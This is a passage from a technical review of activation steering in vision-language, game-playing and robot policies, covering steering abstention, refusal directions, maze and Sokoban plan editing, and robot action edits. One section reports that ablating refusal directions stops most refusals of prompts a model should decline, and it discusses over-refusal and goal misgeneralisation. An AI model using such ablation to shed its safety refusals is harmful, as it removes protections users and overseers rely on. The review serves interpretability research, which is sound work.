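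Abstention fell in every row, but the quality of the extra answers varied. For Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, most of them were correct. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing yes or no would produce. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 93% to 67%. Either the model was right to abstain on many of these questions, or the steering impaired its ability to answer them. Phi-3-Vision gave more correct answers on POPE without more errors, so in that case the instruction had suppressed answers that the model could give. Adding r instead raised Qwen3-VL's abstentions on VQA-v2 from 32% to 45% and lowered its correct answers to 51%.

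Gupta and Chakraborty argue that a model still "sees" the answer when it abstains. Their evidence is that blurring the image lowers the score of the first token of the reply. But when the model abstains, that token is part of the refusal, so the test shows that the refusal depends on the image. It does not establish that the model had the correct answer available.

Gupta and Chakraborty also say they estimated the directions once, from Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, and reused them in other settings. Reuse on GQA and POPE is plausible because the model and the instruction stay the same, but reuse in other models is harder to explain. Xing and colleagues' emotion vectors had almost no selective effect in another model until they rotated them to match it. Phi-3-Vision's activations also contain 3,072 numbers and Qwen3-VL-8B's contain 4,096, so the same vector cannot be added to both. Gupta and Chakraborty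 may have used a separate direction for each model or a conversion step that the paper does not describe. They report no random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the change any disturbance of that size would cause.

### Declining when the image lacks the answer

Suresh and colleagues tested such controls while steering three models toward refusal. Their questions come from MoHoBench, which has four categories: questions that need context from outside the image, questions with a false premise, subjective or philosophical questions, and vague questions. Without any instruction, the models refused only 14% to 35% of the questions.

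To find each model's steering direction, Suresh and colleagues used a separate set of these questions. They selected some that the unmodified model refused and some that it answered, matched by category, and computed the mean-difference vector that points toward refusal. All the questions were harmless, so the vector does not reflect a contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They scaled it to length 1, chose one layer and strength per model on validation questions, and kept these settings for every test.

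The test covered 900 questions about 176 new images, with no instruction or one of three instructions placed before or after the question. Steering raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and condition, by 1.1 to 15.1 points, and 20 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Telling the model to refuse when the evidence is missing had a larger effect than steering.

With no instruction, steering InternVL3-2B turned 90 answers into refusals and 18 refusals into answers, a net gain of 72 refusals in 900, or 8 points. Of the 90 new refusals, 61 cited missing evidence and 29 gave no clear reason. Steering had the least effect on subjective questions, with gains of only 1.6 to 2.6 points when there was no instruction.

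Suresh and colleagues repeated the test with a random direction of the same length and with a direction built from shuffled labels, each with and without the evidence instruction before the question. The real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either control, and all 12 comparisons were statistically significant. These controls are useful but limited, because each model had only one random and one shuffled direction. Luo and colleagues found in their audit that shuffled directions vary widely, so a single draw could make the real direction look better or worse than it is.

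To check for indiscriminate refusal, Suresh and colleagues also asked for plain descriptions of the images, such as "List the main objects visible in the image". The models refused none of 704 such requests, with or without steering, and accuracy on 650 MMMU questions changed by less than half a point. But this is a lenient test, because any image can be described. Fine-tuned versions of the same models, which refused 88% to 95% of the unanswerable questions, also refused no description requests. A stricter test would pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one about the same image, which this experiment didn't do.

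The refusal rate alone is a poor measure because the fine-tuned models used the language of refusal but still attempted an answer in up to 31% of their replies.

### One direction or several

The three vectors come from different contrasts. One captures the effect of having just written "Sorry,", another the difference between abstaining and answering under a cautious instruction, and the third the difference between questions that a model naturally refuses and those it answers. Nobody has compared all three in one model. The closest evidence comes from language models, where *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built directions from 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions with missing details, and requests that treat the model as a person.

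In Gemma 2, directions from different kinds of prompts typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same kind usually had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between kinds. A direction from wrongly refused harmless requests had a similarity of only about 0.10 with one from correctly refused harmful requests, when both used answered harmless requests as the baseline.

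The kinds of refusal nevertheless share a large component. In Gemma 2, removing the direction for any single kind prevented no more than 14% of the model's refusals of prompts that it should decline, while removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds prevented 81%. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, where removing some single directions prevented 39% and 74% of refusals, but removing the mixed direction prevented the most in both.

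At high strength, ten of the 11 directions made all three models refuse at least 85% of prompts, harmless ones included. The exception was the direction from questions with missing details, which made Qwen refuse about half of the prompts and Llama about two thirds. The paper concludes that the directions trade refusal against over-refusal almost identically and differ mainly in the style of the refusal. The similarity in this trade-off is less clear at moderate strength. At a strength of 30, every direction made Gemma 2 refuse 91% to 99% of the prompts that called for refusal, but refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. The four directions from questions with missing information or requests beyond the model's abilities gave the lowest refusal rates on harmless prompts, at 38% to 40%.

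In Gemma 2, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about the model's own limits in all 25 test cases, while the direction from requests for help with crimes produced refusals on safety grounds in 88%. The vision-language results fit this pattern, since with Suresh and colleagues' direction at most 1.1% of the test questions went from being answered to being refused on safety grounds.

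The evidence therefore suggests that refusal has several directions with a substantial shared part, although for vision-language models this is still an inference. Because of the shared part, a direction built from one kind of refusal can also trigger others, so even a suitable direction still needs a gate. To make a model admit that an image lacks the answer, it is still better to build the direction from questions of that kind, because one built from harmful requests would probably produce refusals that tell the user the request is unsafe.

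## Steering game-playing agents

Game-playing agents are convenient for testing steering because anyone can check whether an agent walked to a given square. Researchers have closely studied both the maze policy of Mini and colleagues and networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### A maze policy with two goals

The maze policy has 3.5 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the top-right corner earned nearly the same reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese can be anywhere, the policy sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it on the way to the corner. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation, because the policy competently pursues a goal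 its developers did not intend.

Mini and colleagues ran the policy in about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A logistic regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. The policy was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the decision square, or closer to that square in a straight line.

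Mini and colleagues interpret the effect of straight-line distance as evidence that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, since walls can make the path to nearby cheese long. The regression supports this only modestly. Accuracy fell to 81.7% without the straight-line distance and to 81.9% without the number of steps. The best predictor was the distance between the cheese and the corner, which reflects how far the maze departed from those used in training. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%.

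### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The 128 grids halfway through the network, called channels, are coarse maps of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels on mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 with high values at the cheese's location.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, they ran it in one maze and replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should affect the policy only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with some other information.

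The support is weaker when the effect is averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in the 11 channels' values from another maze changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when that maze's cheese was at a random location and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made no clear difference. Small averages are expected, because at most squares in a corridor the best move is the same wherever the cheese is. Even so, the cheese's location explains less than a third of the average change from swapping the 11 channels.

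### Moving the goal with one number

Mini and colleagues then edited one of the 11 channels by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5. The board has 25 × 25 squares and the channel has 16 × 16 cells, so a square in column 20 corresponds to about the 13th column of cells (20 × 16/25 = 12.8). Although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations, the policy often ignored the real cheese and walked to the area around the square matching that cell.

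To measure how well this works across a maze, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ)^(1/n)

where πᵢ is the probability of the correct move at step i of the shortest path to the target. For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and P is 0.71. Taking the nth root makes short and long paths comparable.

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695. These averages can give too favourable an impression because P is a score per step. If each step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

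Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, evidently because the policy's tendency to go to that corner persists and counteracts the edit.

### A cheese vector and a top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors, each from a single contrast pair with the agent at its starting square:

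v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

v_corner = h(maze with a path opened higher into the top-right corner) − h(original maze)

At every move they added αv to the activation h, with α = +1 or −1. Their appendix describes the corner vector in this order, while the formula in their main text reverses the two mazes and includes the cheese in only one. The appendix version fits the reported effects better.

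At the decision squares of 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the policy much less likely to turn toward the cheese, while adding it had no effect. Adding the corner vector made the policy more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Other values of α made little difference. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects.

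Mini and colleagues describe no random-vector control for these experiments, but the different effects of adding and subtracting the vector partly make up for this. Both changes are the same size, so if any disturbance of that size turned the policy away from the cheese, adding the vector would have done so too.

### Whether the cheese vector represents a goal

The cheese vector does not seem to represent how strongly the policy pursues cheese, because adding it does not strengthen the pursuit and a vector from one maze does not work in every other. In the examples that Mini and colleagues examined, a vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there lay within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. In most examples, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, although the effects differed in at least one maze.

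The vector therefore seems to represent cheese at a particular place. Suppose a channel had only four cells, and cheese at the second cell gave the activation (0, 3, 0, 0). The cheese vector would be the same, and subtracting it would leave zeros, as if there were no cheese. In a maze with cheese at the fourth cell, the same subtraction would give (0, −3, 0, 3), so the later layers would still receive the signal for the real cheese. The subtraction should tolerate small differences in the cheese's position, because each cell of the real channel covers more than one tile.

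Averaging over many contrast pairs would probably not produce a general cheese vector at this layer. These channels mainly encode location, so an average over 100 cheese positions would leave a faint trace at each one.

This interpretation could also explain the asymmetry. If the later layers respond mainly to whether the cheese signal is present, adding it again in a maze that already has cheese changes little, while subtracting it removes the signal. The original mazes lack the extra path into the corner, so adding the corner vector supplies a missing signal, but there is no signal for subtraction to remove. If so, subtracting the corner vector should work in mazes where that path is already open, which Mini and colleagues do not report testing. They suggest instead that the policy tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it, but then subtracting the vector should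 lower that priority.

The cheese vector hides an object from the policy but does not change the policy's tendency to seek such objects. To stop the policy from pursuing an object wherever it appears, an operator would need a new vector for each position, or an edit that finds the object's signal in the activation and removes it.

### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. Good play requires planning many moves ahead.

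*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the rules. The network, of a type called DRC, has three recurrent layers that carry their activations from one move to the next. It runs these layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

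Bush and colleagues tested whether these numbers contain a plan. For each square, they defined two labels based on what happened later in the game:

- the direction from which the agent next steps onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off the square, or "never"

They then trained linear probes, classifiers that give each label k the score w_k·g, where g is the activation at that square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. These probes predicted both labels far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed information about its future moves that a linear classifier could not easily read from the board. Across the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

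### Writing a different plan

The probe weights also serve as steering vectors. To write "the agent steps onto this square from the left" into the network, Bush and colleagues added the corresponding weights at that square:

g' = g + w_k

The experiment used levels with a short and a long route to the same result, in which the unsteered network always took the short one. The agent had to walk to the area with the boxes in one set of levels and push a box to a target in the other. The intervention added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route at every move, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. It succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The table gives average success rates for five trained probes and for five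 random ones with vectors of similar length.

| Layer steered | Agent takes long route, trained probes | Agent, random probes | Box takes long route, trained probes | Box, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every case, but the random ones did surprisingly well. For the agent's route, the random probes' results varied so much (a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points) that at least one of the five must have succeeded on most levels. Disturbing every square of the short route may be enough to make the network avoid it, whatever the vector represents. The box result at layer 3 is therefore the clearest evidence that the direction matters, even though the success rate there is lower than for the agent's route.

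The interventions failed when the steering strength was too low or too high, as happens with other kinds of model. Steering more squares of the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate on both types of level, and did so much more on levels testing the agent's route than on those testing the box's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's route mainly in terms of which squares to avoid.

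Steering could also make the network play better. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. Without steering, the network always pushed the first box onto its target immediately, which blocked the corridor, so it solved none of these levels. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels it had failed. The network solved most of these levels when it could process the board for several extra steps before moving, so the vector seems to supply part of a plan that the network had not had time to compute. Because the experimenter has to know the right move, this method tests whether the network uses its plan but is not a practical way to improve play.

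The best layer depended on what the vector represented. Vectors for the agent's step worked well at layer 2, where vectors for the box's push did no better than random ones. At layer 3, the box vectors were much more successful than the agent vectors.

### Box directions and agent directions on hard levels

Handmade levels with one short and one long route are easy to steer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult levels from a standard collection. They found that they needed a more precise edit, which raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to a fixed value α:

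h' = h + max(0, α − h·p) · p / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector for that direction. Suppose p = (2, 0), the activation h = (1, 3) and α = 10. The current score h·p is 2, so the edit must add 8. It does this by adding 8p/‖p‖² = (4, 0) to h, which gives (5, 3), with a score of 10. Adding p itself would give (3, 3), with a score of 6. If the score is already above α, this edit changes nothing. The intervention also sets the scores of the other labels at that square to 0.

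They measured how often the agent then made the move the edit specified. The average column covers about 24,000 edits. In the best-case column, a situation is a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

| Information written into the network | Probe accuracy (F1) | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
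| Which box to move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target to fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe can predict the agent's moves fairly well from activations that have little effect when edited. The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but gave even less control.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed that the edit seemed to work only when the new push did not leave the box obviously stuck, for example against a wall with its target elsewhere. This may explain the large gap between the average and best-case results for boxes. The network evidently combines the edited direction with other information about the board, which limits the operator's control but also lets a steered network avoid some of the worst moves.

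The edits also had to be repeated. In an almost empty level, the agent followed the route specified by the edit for the four moves that the edit was active. When the edit stopped, the network computed a shorter route, which the agent took. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that their edits changed activations only at the square where the box or agent currently stood, leaving the old plan in the activations at other squares.

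These results seem to contradict those of Bush and colleagues, who had more success steering the agent's route than the box's. Differences between the test levels probably explain most of the discrepancy. In Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels, the agent had to walk a long way before reaching any box, while in the standard levels it spends many moves pushing one. The direction of a push determines where the agent must stand and which way it must move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent directions could decide between two equally good walking routes but had less influence when there were many possible paths. They conclude that the network relies on box directions when these are available and uses agent directions as secondary guidance.

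### Editing the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found that probes had also understated the influence of the agent directions. The study examined all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that many directly represent a move in one direction. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box there will move right. The study identified 20 such channels for boxes, 10 for the agent, and 29 that combine directions.

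To test whether these 59 path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels and by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

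They then edited the channels according to their labels and counted how often they could make the agent take some alternative action. This measure is similar to the best case in the 2024 study.

| What the edit changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Channels for the next action | 98.9–99.7% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
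| Agent probe | 20.7% |

Editing the agent channels directly worked more than twice as often as using the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, so part of its edit does not affect the action. The comparison may not be exact, since the probe figures match those of the 2024 study, which used hard levels, while the 2025 study mostly used medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the box and agent results to their test, which included moments when the agent was pushing a box and the agent channels had no influence. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are less informative about planning because these channels feed directly into the choice of move.

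The study also describes how the network builds its plan, which helps to explain why an edit to one square fades. The weights between path channels extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When a single square is edited, its neighbours therefore continue to extend the old route into it.

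Taufeeque and colleagues used the same knowledge to change the network's weights. The network had trained on 10 × 10 boards, and multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 let it solve a 40 × 40 level. This is weight editing, not activation steering, but it shows a benefit of understanding how the network represents a plan, since no contrast pair would have suggested that change.

### Building a vector from whole games

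The maze and Sokoban methods depend on knowing where in the network to look. The usual method for steering language models needs only examples of two behaviours, and *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) applies it to a small agent that can reach its goal by either of two routes. During training, the agent learned only to reach the goal, and the experimenters introduced a preferred route afterwards. They then contrast activations from successful games along the preferred route with those from successful games along the other. Every step gets the same label as the game it belongs to.

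This labelling confounds the agent's choice of route with its position, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with sentences about happy and sad people. If the agent chooses its route at one step out of 20, the other 19 contribute activations from before the choice or from squares on only one route. The mean difference could then mostly represent being on the preferred route, much as the cheese vector represented cheese at one place, and adding it at the fork might not make the agent choose that route. A better contrast would use only the steps at the fork, where the position is the same and only the next move differs.

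The paper's own method estimates the vector from a behavioural objective instead. It makes one gradient update to offsets at two layers, without changing the network's weights, and chooses the steering strength using separate validation games. The experiments compare it with a random direction and with fine-tuning. This kind of approach needs no labelled contrast between activations, but it needs games in which the agent's behaviour can be scored. These are easy to collect in a grid and much harder to collect for a robot.

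## Steering robot and navigation policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually build one by further training a vision-language model on recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA and π0-FAST encode movements as tokens and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with words. π0.5 and GR00T instead add an action expert, a separate network that turns random noise into a short sequence of continuous movements over several denoising steps. The action expert uses flow matching, as Flux.1 does for images.

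The experimenter can steer the language model or the action expert. In π0.5 the two share attention layers, while in GR00T N1.7 cross-attention layers pass the language model's output to the action expert (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*).

Errors can also build up, since each movement changes what the policy sees next, as in the maze. If an edit moves a gripper 1 millimetre too far left at every step and the policy doesn't correct it, the gripper is 5 centimetres off after 50 steps, and the policy has to act on a view its training may not have covered. Many policies handle such shifts badly. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly lowered OpenVLA's success rate to 0%.

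### Neurons that match words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered OpenVLA and π0-FAST without contrast pairs. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward part whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = a₁(x)w₁ + a₂(x)w₂ + … + aₘ(x)wₘ

The activation aᵢ(x) of neuron i depends on the input x, and training fixes the list wᵢ. Applying the model's final matrix to wᵢ gives a score for every token, and the highest-scoring tokens show which words the neuron promotes. For one neuron in π0-FAST, these tokens include "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues grouped neurons with similar words and set their activations to a constant α.

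Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) promotes "fast", w₂ = (0, 1) promotes something else, and their activations are 0.5 and 3. The output is then (0.5, 3). Setting the first activation to 10 changes the output to (10, 3). In general, setting activation aᵢ to α adds (α − aᵢ)wᵢ to the output, so the size of the edit depends on how active the neuron already was.

Häon and colleagues tested whether neurons keep their connection to words in models that output only movements. They checked ten neurons per layer in π0 and in the vision-language model it came from, and found recognisable word patterns about equally often in both.

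They tested OpenVLA on ten long tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household manipulation. The gripper moved 28% farther on average when they edited the "fast" neurons than when they edited the "slow" ones. Standardised effect sizes varied widely between settings, from −0.09 to 1.42. These figures compare two opposite edits, so they don't show how much either one changed the robot's movement compared with no steering. For "up" neurons, editing only the later half of the layers had almost as much effect as editing all of them, and editing only the earlier half had very little.

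The physical test used π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations with low, medium and high lifts, or with slow, medium and fast movements, without mentioning these differences in the instructions. They then edited six neurons per concept and made ten runs per condition. Editing the "low" neurons gave the lowest lifts and editing the "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements, but editing the "high" or "fast" neurons gave about the same results as no steering. Editing six randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, and adding the concept words to the instruction had a weaker effect than editing the neurons.

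In the speed test, the arm executed only the unsteered movements, while the steered model predicted its own movements from the same observations. The comparison is fair at each step, but it doesn't show what happens when slower movements change the later observations. In the lift test, the arm executed the steered movements. Häon and colleagues measured height and displacement, but not how often the steered robot completed its task.

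*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tests the same kind of edit on DualVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings. Activating "forward" neurons while counteracting "turn" neurons raised the share of forward movements by 3.2% and lowered left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. The test covered five episodes, so the difference between left and right may be due to chance.

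### A matrix from successful and failed runs

Changing a robot's speed does not necessarily make it succeed more often. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, built an edit directly from success and failure. They run the policy 15 times on a task and record the activations at one layer of the part that generates the actions. For the successful runs and the failed runs separately, they compute the covariance matrix R, which measures how the activations vary around that group's average, and convert it into a matrix called a conceptor:

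C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

In a direction where the activations have variance λ, C multiplies by λ/(λ + α⁻²). This is close to 1 for directions with a large variance and close to 0 for the others, and α sets where the change happens. The two matrices combine into

C_steer = (C_success⁻¹ + (I − C_failure)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

which keeps the directions that vary a lot in successful runs and little in failed ones. The steering step multiplies the activation h by a mixture of C_steer and the identity matrix:

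h' = hMᵀ, with M = (1 − β)I + βC_steer

Suppose α = 1, the successful runs have variance 4 in both of two directions, and the failed runs have variances 4 and 0.25. The conceptors then scale the two directions by (0.8, 0.8) for success and (0.8, 0.2) for failure, and the formula gives C_steer the values 0.19 and 0.67. With β = 0.5, M multiplies the components of h by 0.60 and 0.83, shrinking the second less, so h = (3, 4) becomes (1.79, 3.33).

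COAST differs from a mean-difference vector in more than its number of directions. Its formula subtracts each group's average, which removes the information a mean-difference vector is made from, and it never adds anything to the activation. Miao and colleagues report that C_steer keeps only about 1% of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5, so the edit multiplies most of the activation by roughly 1 − β. Some of the benefit could come from this shrinking.

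The table gives success rates on new object positions or scenes. COAST uses one matrix for all denoising steps here. The autoencoder column shows results for steering with sparse autoencoder features. Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a language model.

| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Mean-difference vector | Autoencoder features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
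| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

COAST did best in every row. Miao and colleagues chose early checkpoints for LIBERO and MetaWorld because fully trained models fail too rarely to supply failed runs. Grant and colleagues measured an 86% success rate for a fully trained, unsteered π0.5 on the same group of long LIBERO tasks, so steering brought the early checkpoint most of the way to what further training achieves. The GR00T and Diffusion Policy checkpoints were fully trained, so their gains of 16 and 13 points are better evidence that steering helps a finished policy.

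Using a separate matrix for each denoising step raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO from 76% to 80%, but made little difference on MetaWorld and RoboCasa. Reusing one edit across steps works well here, as it did in Flux.1.

Miao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a physical arm that had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet. COAST raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points, with 15 trials per task. On the microwave task, a matrix built from a single successful run raised the rate to 46%.

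A matrix built for one task sometimes helped another. For opening a drawer in RoboCasa, the task's own matrix added 14 points, while one from a coffee-machine task added 60. Miao and colleagues picked the best result from several source tasks, so the 60-point figure overstates the typical gain from transfer. They attribute transfer to tasks failing in similar ways. The overlap between two tasks' failure activations correlated with the gain at 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, but this accounts for only 9% and 24% of the variation.

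### An edit that changes as the robots move

COAST uses the same matrix throughout a run. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, instead compute a new edit at every step. Their policy flies eight small quadrotors to assigned goals while avoiding obstacles and one another. Das and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a 30-number activation and select the features that correlate best with the behaviour they want, such as a particular velocity. A small steering network then reads the state of the robot and outputs a multiplier m and an offset c for each selected feature ℓ:

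ℓ' = mℓ + c

The rest of the original policy then computes the rotor thrusts from the edited activation. Das and colleagues train the steering network by reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each behaviour.

In the three tests, the quadrotors had to follow a set velocity, fly in square formations, and avoid surveillance cameras. The table gives the error or the number of camera sightings, followed by the share of runs without a collision.

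| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Formation error | Camera sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 (99.0%) | 0.280 (99.5%) | 3,597 (99.1%) |
| Fixed amount of one feature | 0.305 (99.0%) | 0.466 (22.3%) | – |
| Learned multipliers only | 0.318 (98.8%) | 0.276 (99.2%) | 3,453 (97.0%) |
| Learned offsets only | 0.129 (80.6%) | 0.096 (76.4%) | 1,261 (45.8%) |
| Both | 0.085 (98.7%) | 0.086 (98.5%) | 1,151 (96.5%) |

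The fixed edit, which resembles ordinary activation steering, either did little or caused collisions. A formation requires a quadrotor to move left at one moment and right at another, so no fixed edit can suit every moment. Multipliers alone probably did little because an inactive feature stays at zero when multiplied.

The steering network also learned from information the original policy never had, such as the positions of the cameras. The camera test therefore shows that activations are a good place to connect a new controller, not that the policy already contained a way of hiding. Fine-tuning the policy's weights gave a larger formation error (0.199) and more collisions (93.5% of runs were collision-free). Editing all 30 numbers directly, without the autoencoder, raised the formation error to 0.797.

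Das and colleagues also ran the system on small physical quadrotors without further training. They show example flights in which four quadrotors stay close together around an obstacle that splits the unsteered group, but give no success rates.

### Making a navigation model reason

Makowski and colleagues used a plain mean-difference vector on AwareVLN, a navigation model that can either write out its reasoning or output an action directly. The model reasoned in 12% of its decisions with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a lower fisheye camera matching the one on their robot.

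The steering vector was computed from activations that led to reasoning and activations that led to an action, then added at one layer for the first output token. The test used 306 decisions with the fisheye camera.

| Steering strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

This is clear evidence that the direction matters, but not that more reasoning improves navigation. Makowski and colleagues tested whether it does on a real robot in just over 40 trials, with 12 instructions in eight scenes. The unsteered policy always went first. If it took a wrong route or got stuck in a loop, an operator switched on steering at strength 3. The success rate was 37.2% for the unsteered policy and 74.4% after steering.

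These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, of which 16 succeeded initially and another 16 succeeded after the operator stepped in. The second percentage therefore includes the benefit of a second attempt and of a person noticing the failure. Repeating the failed trials with a random vector, or with no vector, would show how often the robot recovers anyway.

### Instructions that a policy encodes but does not obey

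Grant and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the late layers of five vision-language-action models to tell apart different kinds of instruction, such as a correct one, an empty one and a negated one. The classifiers were over 99% accurate for every model. But π0.5 completed a task in 96.7% of 30 runs when told not to do it, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The classification was easy, because an empty instruction is nothing like a full sentence. The high accuracy shows that information about the instruction reaches the late layers, but it doesn't show that the policy represents what "don't" requires of it.

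Whether the instruction matters depends on the scene and the model. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. The scene usually makes the task clear in LIBERO's object tasks but is ambiguous in its goal tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, and SmolVLA and X-VLA are smaller models.

| Model | Object tasks, correct → empty | Goal tasks, correct → empty |
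|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | – |

Wulff and Cangelosi measured how changes of wording affect the predicted movements of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded steps. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, while naming an object that was not in the scene had little effect. The ranking is less certain for π0.5, where their fast gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.09 with exact replacement of activations, compared with 0.95 for GR00T. Their measure compares each prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that the wording influences the movement but not that the model follows the wording correctly.

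This gap limits how useful a classifier is for steering, as it did with the Sokoban probes. Grant and colleagues therefore recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them, step by step, while π0.5 performed another task in a different scene. The movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time, compared with 52% on SmolVLA and 57% on GR00T, so the effect depends on the architecture.

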